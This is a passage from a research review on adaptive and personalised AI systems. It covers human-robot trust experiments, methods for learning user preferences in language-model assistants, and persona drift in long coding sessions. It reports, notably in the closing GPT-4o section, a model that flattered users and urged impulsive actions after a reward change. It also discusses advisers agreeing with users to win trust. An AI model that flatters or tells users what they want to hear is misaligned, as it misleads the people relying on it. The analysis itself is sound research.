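In their experiments, Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies:

- The non-learner assumes that the person's priorities are the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's priorities and uses them to predict the person's trust and choices, but its advice still serves its own priorities.
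- The adaptive learner adopts the estimated priorities as its own.

The non-adaptive learner lets researchers separate the effect of learning about someone from the effect of acting on what the system has learned.

### Two experiments with different starting estimates

All 54 participants were students at the University of Michigan, and each completed one mission with each strategy, in varying order. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the adviser started from an average of earlier participants' priorities, which favoured health. In the second, with 24 people, it had no starting information, so it treated every weight as equally likely.

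| Starting estimate and strategy | Average trust (0–1) | Advice followed (of 40) | Intention to rely on it (1–7) | Workload (0–100) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| Informed, non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| Informed, adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed, non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
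| Uninformed, non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed, adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed start, adaptation made no significant difference to trust, workload (p = .089) or performance (p = .136). With the uninformed start, people trusted the adaptive learner more than either alternative and followed its advice more often. Workload, measured with five of the six NASA-TLX scales, also differed significantly between the strategies. Participants felt less frustrated with the adaptive learner and thought they had performed better, but the objective score, which weighted remaining health and time by each person's stated priorities, did not differ significantly.

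In the second experiment, the non-adaptive learner did little better than the non-learner. Learning the person's priorities apparently helped little unless the adviser also acted on them.

People trusted the non-learner with the informed start about as much as the adaptive learner without it, and followed their advice equally often. The comparison is rough because it is between different groups of people, but it suggests that the benefit came from a good fit with the user and that learning was one way to achieve it. Developers who know their users well enough may get the same benefit from a system that never changes.

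The uninformed non-learner was also a weak baseline. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an earlier report on 12 people, that the non-adaptive strategies took their priorities from the same uninformed starting estimate. That estimate averages 0.5. Under the simulation's costs, an adviser with that weight would never recommend the armoured robot, even though 23 of the 40 sites held threats. The costs may have differed in the experiments with people, but the adaptive learner was clearly being compared with advisers that suited most participants badly.

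The 2024 chapter reports the same 24-person experiment again, and the 12-person report used the same design and was written before data collection had finished, so the three publications should not count as three confirmations.

The only significant difference with the informed start was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = .012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable, but they did not ask participants about predictability. The result could also be due to chance, because they compared the strategies on seven measures. If the measures were independent and there were no real differences, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one p-value below the usual .05 threshold.

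### Agreement as the source of trust

In the 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment made similar choices whichever adviser they had, because the screen usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive learner came to recommend those choices, and the researchers suspect that this agreement reduced workload and raised trust. The similarity in choices would also explain why performance did not improve.

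Agreement would also make the adviser easier to predict. Someone who always expected it to recommend their own eventual choice would have been right about 89% of the time with the adaptive learner and 70% with the non-learner. The first figure is probably too high, because people chose after seeing the advice and may sometimes have changed their minds to match it. Still, adaptation need not reduce predictability if the system adapts towards the person's own preferences, which they already know well.

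However, that is a special case. The toolbar and the muscle decoder also adapted to their users, but users could not predict the decoder's new weights from what they wanted.

A person may not trust an adviser even when it shares their priorities. In the simulations, trust stayed low when both the person and the adviser were extremely cautious. The adviser planned for the average result, while the simulated person judged it by what happened at each site. Each time the armoured robot entered an empty building, the advice looked like a waste of time. The simulations also suggest that matching priorities matters mainly when danger is high. When threats were rare, people could still work well with advisers whose priorities were quite different from theirs.

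### When the person is wrong

People can prefer speed to safety without being mistaken, but they can also misjudge how likely a threat is. The adviser has information about likely threats that the participant does not see. Suppose a site has a 70% chance of a threat, but someone with a health weight of 0.7 believes the chance is only 30%. Given the simulation's costs, they will go in without the armoured robot because they underestimate the danger. The adviser assumes they know the odds, so it will estimate their health weight as lower than it is. It may then recommend going in unprotected at other dangerous sites, and the person may take this agreement as confirmation of their judgement.

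Bhat and colleagues suggest using similar methods in a rehabilitation robot, which has to balance a patient's tolerance of pain against long-term recovery. The risk is that a patient who skips exercises because they mistakenly believe pain means injury could gradually teach the robot to ask for less. The patient might trust the robot more and find the sessions easier while recovering more slowly.

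Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, analyse this conflict mathematically. They assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they accept the AI's advice with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them in the cases where they feel confident:

*chance of accepting = 1 − rate of disagreement in confident cases*

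For example, suppose a person handles 100 cases. They feel confident about 60 and get 48 of those right, and they get 20 of the other 40 right. An adviser that copies the person may be right in only 22 of the 40 uncertain cases. The person accepts all its advice on them, so the team gets 70 cases right. A second adviser is right in 36 of the uncertain cases but contradicts the person in 30% of the confident ones. The person accepts its advice only 70% of the time, but the team gets about 79 cases right. An adviser that agreed with the person in the confident cases and was right in 36 of the uncertain ones would help the team get 84 right.

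Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model generally cannot be the best both at agreeing with people where they are confident and at being accurate where they are not. They therefore train a separate model for each job and show the answer of whichever model is more confident. In tests based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary model. The tests used their formula to predict how people would respond to the advice, so the size of the gain depends on whether the formula is right.

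The formula may also understate the risk of agreeing with the person. In the example, the person is confident but wrong in 12 cases, and the agreeable adviser confirms all 12 mistakes. This does no harm in the model because a confident person never changes their mind. In practice, some people might check if the adviser objected. A person might also quickly lose trust in the adviser if they discovered that it had agreed with them to keep their trust.

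### An assistant that retrains during the session

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of learning during a task. The participants used MATB-II, a NASA simulator in which one person does four jobs at once: keeping a crosshair on a moving target, resetting faulty gauges and lights, balancing fuel tanks and answering radio instructions. An assistant can take over one job at a time.

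The study tested three assistants. The rule-based one stepped in when it estimated that the person was overloaded, and took the job furthest from the one they were doing. The pre-trained one had learned from recorded sessions of nine earlier participants, using information about the tasks and bodily signals such as heart rate. The fine-tuned one started as a copy of the pre-trained one and kept training on data from the current session.

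Each of the 19 participants spent 52.5 minutes with the rule-based assistant and another 52.5 minutes with one of the two learned versions, so only nine or ten people used each learned version. The questionnaire items in the table use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Rule-based | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload after the session (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Trust during the tasks (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
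| "The AI works reliably" | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| "It's difficult to identify what the AI will do next" | 4.31 | 4.44 | 3.90 |
| "The AI reacts unpredictably" | 3.68 | 3.22 | 3.50 |
| Missed or wrong radio responses | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Missed gauge and light faults | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |

People had the highest workload with the fine-tuned assistant, and rated it the most reliable after the session. They did best on the radio task and worst on gauges and lights when using it. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning involves a trade-off between personalisation and predictability, and suggest that changes during the session disrupted the work.

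The answers to their questions about predictability do not clearly support this. People found it hard to tell what any of the assistants would do next, though slightly easier with the fine-tuned one. They rated the fine-tuned assistant between the other two on how unpredictably it reacted. The rule-based assistant did badly on both questions although its rules never changed, perhaps because people could not see the estimate of their workload that triggered them. The figures don't show that learning made the assistants less predictable.

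The workload result is uncertain too. The learned versions differed by 9.4 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is below the usual threshold for significance with groups this small. Ratings of physical demand differed more, at 54.5 for the fine-tuned assistant and 28.3 for the pre-trained one. Different people used the two versions, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in how they used the rating scales.

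The contrast with the search mission still makes sense, because the adviser there changed only one number and people could overrule it without penalty. The fine-tuned assistant changed a whole policy and took over some of people's jobs, so they had to notice what it was doing while handling the rest. A system can suit someone better in one job, as this one may have with the radio, but take more work to supervise in the others.

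### When adaptation saves effort

Robots that feed people have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a badly timed spoonful is hard to ignore. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from two earlier experiments. In one, 17 people used a robot that sensed chewing and speech through a pair of glasses and waited until the person seemed ready for the next bite. In the other, 26 people used a robot that monitored their faces and movements for signs of discomfort and adjusted how fast and how close it approached.

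In all 11 comments about workload, people described the adaptive robots as saving effort. They no longer had to signal for each bite or compensate for a robot that always moved the same way. But one person said that the first robot sometimes failed to notice they were still chewing, so they had to watch it. The comments are few, and only one researcher coded each set, but they suggest that results on workload differ because adaptation saves people the work of coordinating when the robot responds as they expect, but adds the work of monitoring it when it doesn't.

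These robots also adapted only their timing, speed or distance. The first did not need to learn, because it applied the same rule at every bite.

People's priorities can also change during a task. Someone may become more careful as the soldier's health runs down, but the search adviser treats w as fixed, so old choices keep skewing its estimate. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a partner for Overcooked that avoids this problem. The partner keeps a probability for each of several types of player and, after every move, shares a small part of the total equally among them. With five types and a 5% share, no type falls below 1%, so the partner can adapt quickly when someone changes strategy. It responds to whichever type is most likely and does not change its network's weights during play.

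In an experiment with 119 people, teams scored higher with this partner than with two others. People also trusted it more than one of those two, which was trained to play well with a varied group, and found the teamwork smoother. The researchers also collected NASA-TLX workload ratings but don't describe an advantage in them.

Two other recent studies differ on whether people trust an adaptive system more. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 people judged an assistant's suggestions in illustrated everyday situations, and their trust and comfort rose as it adapted over several sessions. In a very small pilot for *StretchBot* (2026), people rated an adaptive guidance robot as more relevant than a scripted one but trusted it slightly less (2.67 compared with 3.33). The paper suggests that the scripted robot's greater predictability helped. Both studies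 are weak evidence about joint work under pressure, since the first used storyboards and the second had too few people for a difference of this size to mean much.

### Who should do the adapting?

Most of these systems aim to spare people the trouble of adapting. Flathmann and McNeese, in *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (2022), argue that designers should make more use of people's ability to adjust. In their experiment with 60 participants, people actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. But adjusting takes effort even when it succeeds, and a person who copes well with one change may not welcome another ten minutes later.

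The timing of changes could follow the stages of the work. In *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), Hauptman and colleagues surveyed 103 people about ten imagined situations in which an AI teammate helped a team respond to incidents, and interviewed 22 of them. They varied the teammate's autonomy, or how much it could do without approval. They concluded that teams could set the level of autonomy separately for each stage, based on how formal the procedures were and how predictable the tasks were. For example, an AI teammate might act alone during routine checks but ask first when the team has to improvise.

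A change of this kind happens at a moment the team already recognises, so people could prepare for it, which Singh and colleagues' participants could not do. However, the survey participants were judging descriptions, and people may want different things from a teammate once they have to keep up with it. The survey participants also valued dynamic, human-like adaptation, which a fixed schedule of autonomy levels would not fully provide.

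## Language-model assistants that learn from one user

The search adviser learned a single number about its partner, but a language-model assistant can learn almost anything its user mentions, from a favourite drink to a dislike of long answers. Where the assistant stores what it learns affects how easily the user can notice, understand and undo a change.

### Conversation, memory and weights

The simplest place to keep what an assistant learns about a user is the conversation itself. If a user asks for shorter answers, the model can shorten its next one through in-context learning, which CooT also used in Overcooked. But the model starts afresh when the user opens a new conversation.

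A written memory lasts longer because the software saves short notes about the user, such as "prefers tea when sleepy", and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations.

The assistant can also store what it learns in the model's weights. Retraining a whole model for every user takes a lot of computation, so developers often freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user.

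| Where the learning is stored | When it takes effect | How to undo it | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | At the next reply | Start a new conversation | The text of the conversation |
| Written memory | When the software next retrieves the note | Edit or delete the note | The notes, if the product shows them |
| Weights or adapter | After the next update | Restore a saved copy, which also removes anything learned since | Only numbers, so the user has to watch for changes in behaviour |

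A note in the assistant's memory affects only the tasks for which the software retrieves it, whereas a change to the weights can affect any reply. Users can't fully predict what the assistant will do even when they can read its notes. Someone who sees "likes concise answers" may not know whether a question about a contract will get three sentences or three paragraphs.

### Turning follow-up messages into weight updates

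People often react to an assistant's reply by correcting it or asking for a different style. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these reactions as training data. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), needs no ratings and works as follows:

1. The assistant replies to a request, and the user sends another message.
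2. The software gives the model the original request again, together with the user's later message and an instruction to use it as a guide.
3. The model doesn't write a new reply. The software calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each token (a word or part of a word) of its original reply.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if the later message raised their probability, and less likely if it lowered it.

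The size of the push on each token is called its advantage:

*advantage = log(probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)*

Suppose an assistant drafts an email that begins with "Hey", and the user asks for a formal version. If the follow-up lowers the probability of "Hey" from 20% to 2%, its advantage is −2.3. A word whose probability stays the same has an advantage of 0. The full training objective is to minimise

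*loss = sum over tokens of KL(model without the follow-up ‖ model with the follow-up)*

Training reduces KL, the measure of difference used to keep the Overcooked partner's skills distinct, so that the model learns to reply as if it had already seen the user's reaction. The model given the user's follow-up is held fixed as the target during each update.

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had another language model play a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. The same model then judged whether the trained assistant or the original one suited this user better. The trained assistant won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The software updated the weights after every 16 interactions, so the first 50 interactions produced only about three updates. The trained assistant did at least as well as the original model did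 when its prompt included a full description of the user.

In another test, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the assistant soon reversed what it had learned. A test of 1,500 interactions introduced three preferences, one every 500 interactions, including a dislike of filler praise. The assistant learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones, but the three were compatible, so it never had to give one up for another.

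SDPO has some built-in stability because irrelevant messages barely change the weights. For example, if a user responds to a draft email by asking for 27 × 4, the advantages are close to zero. But SDPO doesn't limit how much the assistant can change over many updates, and it has no step like shadow testing to check an update before the user encounters it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish harmless feedback from a user's attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

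The simulated users were easy to learn from because they were told to comment only on how well each reply matched their preferences, and to do so briefly. Real people change the subject, and sometimes ask for a formal email because of who will receive it rather than a lasting preference for formality. The researchers also trained on 14,000 real conversations, but they pooled many users to improve the model in general. This raised most scores, but one small model's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8, which suggests that feedback on one kind of reply can affect others.

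### Notes that the user can correct

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, leave the weights alone and store preferences as notes in plain language. Their system, PAHF, handles each request in three steps:

1. It searches the user's notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the system asks a question and saves the answer.
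2. It acts, using the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the action, a language model decides whether the correction contains something worth remembering and summarises it. The software merges the summary with the most similar existing note, or adds a new note if none is similar enough.

For example, a robot learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She explains that she prefers tea then, and the robot saves this. Later her preference changes to coffee, but the robot brings tea and she has to correct it again. It has no reason to ask what she wants, because the preference it saved still seems to apply.

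Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. Language models played the users, but fixed rules judged the purchases. The system first learned each user's preferences, then did new tasks without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both stages. The table shows the success rates on the tasks without feedback.

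| System | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (memory with both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, a system that could learn only by asking questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than one with no memory. It had stopped asking because it had a note for everything, but many of the notes were out of date. Letting a system ask questions as well as learn from corrections raised the final success rates only slightly, but it prevented many early mistakes. The success rates before and after the change aren't directly comparable, because even the system without a memory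 did better on the second set of preferences.

A mathematical analysis explains why the system needs both. The expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

*K + γT × m⁻ᵏ*

K is the number of times the user's preferences change, T is the number of tasks, and γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous. For each ambiguous task, the system asks k questions that each divide the possibilities evenly among m answers. Two yes-or-no questions therefore cut the second term to a quarter. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the first term, because the system cannot detect that its notes are out of date. The formula assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change, which a busy person might not do, and that this correction is enough to fix the note.

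PAHF's memory changes only when the user answers a question or corrects something, so the user at least has a chance to know when it changes. They can also tell from a question that the assistant is unsure. It is harder to foresee how widely a change will apply. In the case of Kate's first correction, the robot applied a true note about Coke to a situation where it didn't hold. Liang and colleagues measured success and how often users had to give feedback, which would be a burden on a real user.

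### Training only on what is new

An assistant that trains on everything a person writes may serve them worse. Kim and Kim (2026) show this in *SPRInG*, using abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 Amazon customers. They replayed each person's texts in date order, divided into five periods. The assistant had to produce the texts that the person wrote at the end of each period. The main score, ROUGE-1, measures word overlap between the assistant's text and the person's, from 0 to 1.

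One existing method kept training each person's adapter on their full history as it grew. Its score on abstracts fell from 0.319 to 0.282 between the first and fourth periods after the initial one. A model with no personalisation scored 0.298 in that fourth period.

SPRInG instead looks for texts that suggest the person has changed. It compares the probability of each new text under the original model and under the model with the person's current adapter:

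*drift score = log(original) − log(adapted) + α × log(original)*

The logarithms are averages per token, and α was 1 in the experiments. The first two terms give a high score to texts that the adapter has not yet learned to predict. The third gives a low score to texts to which even the original model assigns a very low probability, because these may be gibberish. The table shows how this works for three invented texts.

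| New text | Log probability, original | Log probability, adapted | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the person's usual style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| In a new style | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Garbled | −6.0 | −6.4 | −5.6 |

The text in a new style scores highest, so SPRInG would train on it first. In each period, it updates the adapter using the 30% of new texts with the highest scores. On abstracts, the adapter averaged 0.324 with this selection, 0.312 with a random 30% and 0.300 with all the new texts. On reviews, the selection made almost no difference (0.313, 0.312 and 0.309).

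The selection keeps the adapter from relearning patterns it has already learned, but its cut-off is a fixed percentage. It therefore treats 30% of a user's texts as signs of change even when their style hasn't changed. A fixed minimum score would let the adapter stay the same when the texts show nothing new.

SPRInG also has a memory, which stores up to 50 texts per person that the adapter still predicts badly. When a stored text is relevant to a new request, the system calculates next-word probabilities with and without it and averages the two sets. On abstracts, the adapter alone raised the average score from 0.301 to 0.324, and the stored texts raised it to 0.351. By a measure based on the longest matching sequence of words, the adapter added 0.008 and the stored texts 0.036. Most of the benefit therefore came from the stored texts, which a user could read and delete. However, reusing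 a person's old phrases raises overlap scores, so these scores may exaggerate the value of a memory.

Nobody used the assistant in this experiment. Kim and Kim confirmed that people's writing changed over the periods much more than random variation would explain, but they caution that these changes don't always reflect a change in preference. For example, a researcher who moves to a new field will write about different things but may want the same kind of help as before.

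### An adapter written by another network

Training an adapter for every user takes a lot of computing, and the alternative of giving the model a person's whole history gets slower as the history grows. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, avoid both by training one shared network that reads a user's latest interactions and produces an adapter directly. The network also keeps a fixed-size set of numbers for each user, called the user state, so it doesn't have to reread the history. Before reading new material, it blends the old state with a default that is the same for everyone:

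*starting state = (1 − Λ) × default state + Λ × previous state*

The network learns the values of Λ, which determine how much of each part of the state is kept. It then updates the state using the new interactions and converts the result into an adapter. The state takes up 8.7 megabytes per user, so a developer could keep a hundred earlier versions in less than a gigabyte and restore any of them. But the user couldn't interpret either the state or the adapter.

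WASP can also wait for enough evidence before updating its adapter. It measures surprise by comparing how badly the personalised and original models predict the user's latest texts, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. If four batches of texts have surprise scores of 0.4, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 0.4, then 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the adapter would change only after the fourth batch. One odd email would probably not trigger an update, but a lasting change in the person's writing would.

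Xie and colleagues introduced the threshold to reduce computation, and found that more frequent updates gave slightly better results. Averaged over reviews and abstracts, ROUGE-1 was 0.339 without personalisation, 0.371 with an update after every batch and 0.369 with a threshold of 1. Using the threshold therefore kept about 94% of the gain. Fewer updates could be worth this small loss for a user who has to get used to each change, though nobody has tested this with users.

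The tests, which replayed real people's histories, also give a rough idea of how much continued learning adds to fixed personalisation. On reviews, the score rose from 0.279 without personalisation to 0.329 with a fixed user state and 0.336 with a state that kept updating, so fixed personalisation gave almost 90% of the gain. On abstracts, the differences were small (0.399, 0.401 and 0.405), and fixed personalisation gave less than half of the gain.

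A better test of stability uses a partly invented dataset of film preferences, in which the researchers changed a user's preferences for some genres and left the others alone. WASP followed 100% of the changed preferences and 99.7% of the unchanged ones, compared with 32.9% and 89.8% for another update method. This matters for predictability because a user who has just said they dislike westerns will expect different advice about westerns but not about comedies.

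Xie and colleagues also checked whether the adapters were personal by measuring the similarity between different users' adapters, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.572 for WASP but 0.998 for an earlier method, which had apparently learned nearly the same adapter for every user.

### Passing remarks and lasting preferences

A user who usually likes short answers may ask for a long one because they have an exam tomorrow. If the assistant saves this as a new preference, it will surprise them next week with another long answer. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose CORE, a system that separates what the assistant can infer from a message and what it should remember.

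CORE keeps a profile with a slot for each kind of preference, such as length of answers, and a probability for each possible value. When a message arrives, it estimates how relevant the message is to each slot, how ambiguous it is, and how far it conflicts with the profile. It then chooses one of three actions for each slot:

- **Commit** changes the profile.
- **Defer** leaves the profile alone because the evidence is relevant but unclear. The assistant may ask the user about it.
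- **Ignore** leaves the profile alone because the message is irrelevant or clearly about a temporary need.

If CORE commits, it calculates the new probability of each value as

*new probability ∝ old probability × exp(g × evidence for that value)*

The strength of the update, g, ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if CORE defers or ignores. Suppose the profile gives an 80% probability that a user prefers short answers to long ones, and a message favours long answers by 2 points of evidence. If g is 1, the probability of "short" drops to 35%, so a single message reverses the profile. If g is 0.25, it drops only to 71%.

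Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark called PERSIST to test whether a user's profile stays accurate after misleading messages. Each dialogue first establishes the user's preferences, then adds vague or temporary hints, and finally applies pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. CORE scored 80.8 for retaining the established preferences under pressure, compared with 71.9 for the best rival. It also shifted less of its belief towards wrong values (10.1 compared with 12.6). When the researchers removed the three actions from CORE, the share of unsupported changes to the profile rose from 11.3% to 22.9%.

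CORE is easier to mislead early on. It wrongly committed 20.9% of the time when the pressure came before any preference was established, and 11.6% of the time when it came after. Users also know least about the assistant at the start and may be slow to spot the mistake.

CORE accepts a clear and lasting change immediately, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its cautious updating may delay changes that people express weakly. It keeps no separate record of deferred evidence, so small hints spread over several conversations might never add up to an update, whereas in WASP they could. CORE can also track only preferences that fit its slots.

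Most of the tests used prepared dialogues. In a human evaluation with controlled scenarios, CORE's average rating was 11.7% higher than the best rival's. Its lead was 12% to 16% for consistency, handling of ambiguity and long-term stability, but under 5% for the quality of its replies. These ratings come closer to measuring perceived predictability than anything in the tests of the other four methods. A product could also announce each commitment as it happens, so that the user knows about the change before it affects a reply.

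### Unintended change in long coding sessions

An assistant's behaviour can also shift when nobody has designed it to learn. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 57 long sessions that 29 people had donated from their work with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. To see how a session affected a model, the researchers copied the session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, which left the original undisturbed.

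The main questions were about the assistant itself, such as its favourite programming language. In a new chat, models often reply that they have no preferences, but after a long session the same model might pick Python and explain why. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The researchers compared these scores with those for answers the assistant gave after meaningless filler text of the same length.

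They first tested 23 models on a single session in which the assistant had taken 9,643 steps. For 17 of the models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was 0.83 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no change. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

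The drift was already present at the first measurement, rather than building up slowly over the session. In a closer look at the early steps, some models shifted almost at once and others after a few dozen steps. A user may therefore never see the original behaviour for long enough to learn it.

When a session grows longer than the amount of text a model can process, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction did not reliably return the assistant to its normal behaviour. Across 169 compactions, drift changed by an average of −0.03 points, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

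A single short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences worked much better. The reminder also included an example of a command in the required format. The table shows average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten of the sessions.

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated formatting requests (three versions) | 1.90–2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
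| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Interrupting the session with any structured request produced part of the improvement. The reminder also nearly supplies the answers, because a model that has just read that it has no preferences will probably not name a favourite language. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted at least 20 further exchanges.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had less success with reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations where language models played students with ADHD. General reminders reduced drift from the assigned character by 22% to 27%, repeating the full description reduced it by 35% to 38%, and instructions that named the specific behaviour to correct reduced it by 87%. None of these methods eliminated drift. Giving reminders only after drift appeared worked no better than giving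 them on a fixed schedule.

The size of the drift in coding sessions is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but other judges disagreed about whether there was a drop. Measures that need no judge give firmer evidence of a change. When asked for one command with no other text, four older Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

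This drift is a response to the general character of long coding work, not personalisation to one user's habits. Ding and colleagues found similar shifts when they shuffled the session or used one from an unrelated project. However, models filled in the details of their next tool command more accurately when they had the history of the same task, so starting a new conversation would undo the drift but also lose this benefit.

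### A profile made before the task

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) gives some of the best evidence that personalisation helps real users. The researchers asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for a fictional lab-grown meat company, using a language-model assistant that was generic, partly personalised or fully personalised. The fully personalised version had a profile of the user's psychological traits, creativity, marketing experience and way of working, based on a survey and an interview with an AI.

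The researchers built the user's profile before the task, so during the task both the personalised assistant and the generic one could learn only from the conversation. About 34% of the personalised assistant's replies reflected the profile, compared with 8% of the generic one's. Such replies were most common in the first three or so exchanges and then became less frequent.

People with the fully personalised assistant wrote campaigns that scored 0.59 points higher out of 10 (p = .005). Campaigns the AI wrote alone all scored 8. A language model gave these scores, but they correlated well with those of 200 human experts (0.72). The gain was smaller, about 0.35 points, when other language models did the scoring. People also trusted the personalised assistant more and felt more confident with it.

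The effect on creativity is less clear. The researchers measured creativity by how much a campaign differed from the average one. Personalisation raised this score among the best third of campaigns, but the average score across all campaigns was about the same with the personalised assistant (52.3) as with the generic one (53.7).

Most users of the generic assistant also thought that it was tailored to them (72%, compared with about 90% of those with the personalised one). A user's impression that an assistant has learned about them is therefore poor evidence that it has, and users might form expectations that the assistant cannot meet.

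Kelley and colleagues compared a fixed profile with no profile. Their results show that an assistant can suit someone better without updating its profile of them during the task, but they don't show whether updating it would have helped further.

### High scores for fit, few tests of foresight

The main scores for SDPO, PAHF, SPRInG, WASP and CORE measure fit, meaning whether a reply matches a preference, an action is the one the user wanted, or a text resembles the user's own. The marketing experiment added ratings of trust and confidence. None of these measures requires a user to predict what the assistant will do.

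Two assistants can both score high on fit but differ widely in predictability. Suppose a user likes short answers and the original model usually writes ten sentences. One trained assistant always writes three, while another writes anything from one to seven. The user would prefer either one to the original in nearly every comparison, but could reliably predict answer length only with the first.

As with menus and robots, a surprise does more harm when the user can't check the choice first. PAHF's shopping agent buys a product and its household robot fetches an object before the user sees the choice, so both need a stricter test than an assistant that only drafts text.

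Researchers could adapt the copying method from the coding study to test users' foresight. They would save the assistant before and after an update, give both versions the same new request, and ask the user which reply the current assistant wrote. If the user can't tell, either the update didn't change the reply to that request or the user hasn't yet learned what changed. Including some requests that the update shouldn't affect would help researchers tell these cases apart and catch side effects, such as the small model's loss of skill at maths and coding.

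## How users react when an assistant's behaviour changes

Users post a lot online when a familiar assistant starts to reply differently. Most of these posts are about changes a provider made for everyone, such as a new model, a stricter filter or a removed feature, rather than changes that came from an assistant learning from one person.

The posts can still show how people notice a change, what bothers them about it and what they do next. Users often can't tell whether a new tone comes from a company's update or from their own feedback, so a learning assistant should prompt some of the same reactions. How often it would do so can't be judged from the posts. Its changes would usually be smaller and would at least aim to suit the person affected. But that person couldn't discuss the change with other users who had seen it, since no one else would see the same one.

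### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update went wrong.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

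Giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if neither signal's scores change. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

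The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked this behaviour. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

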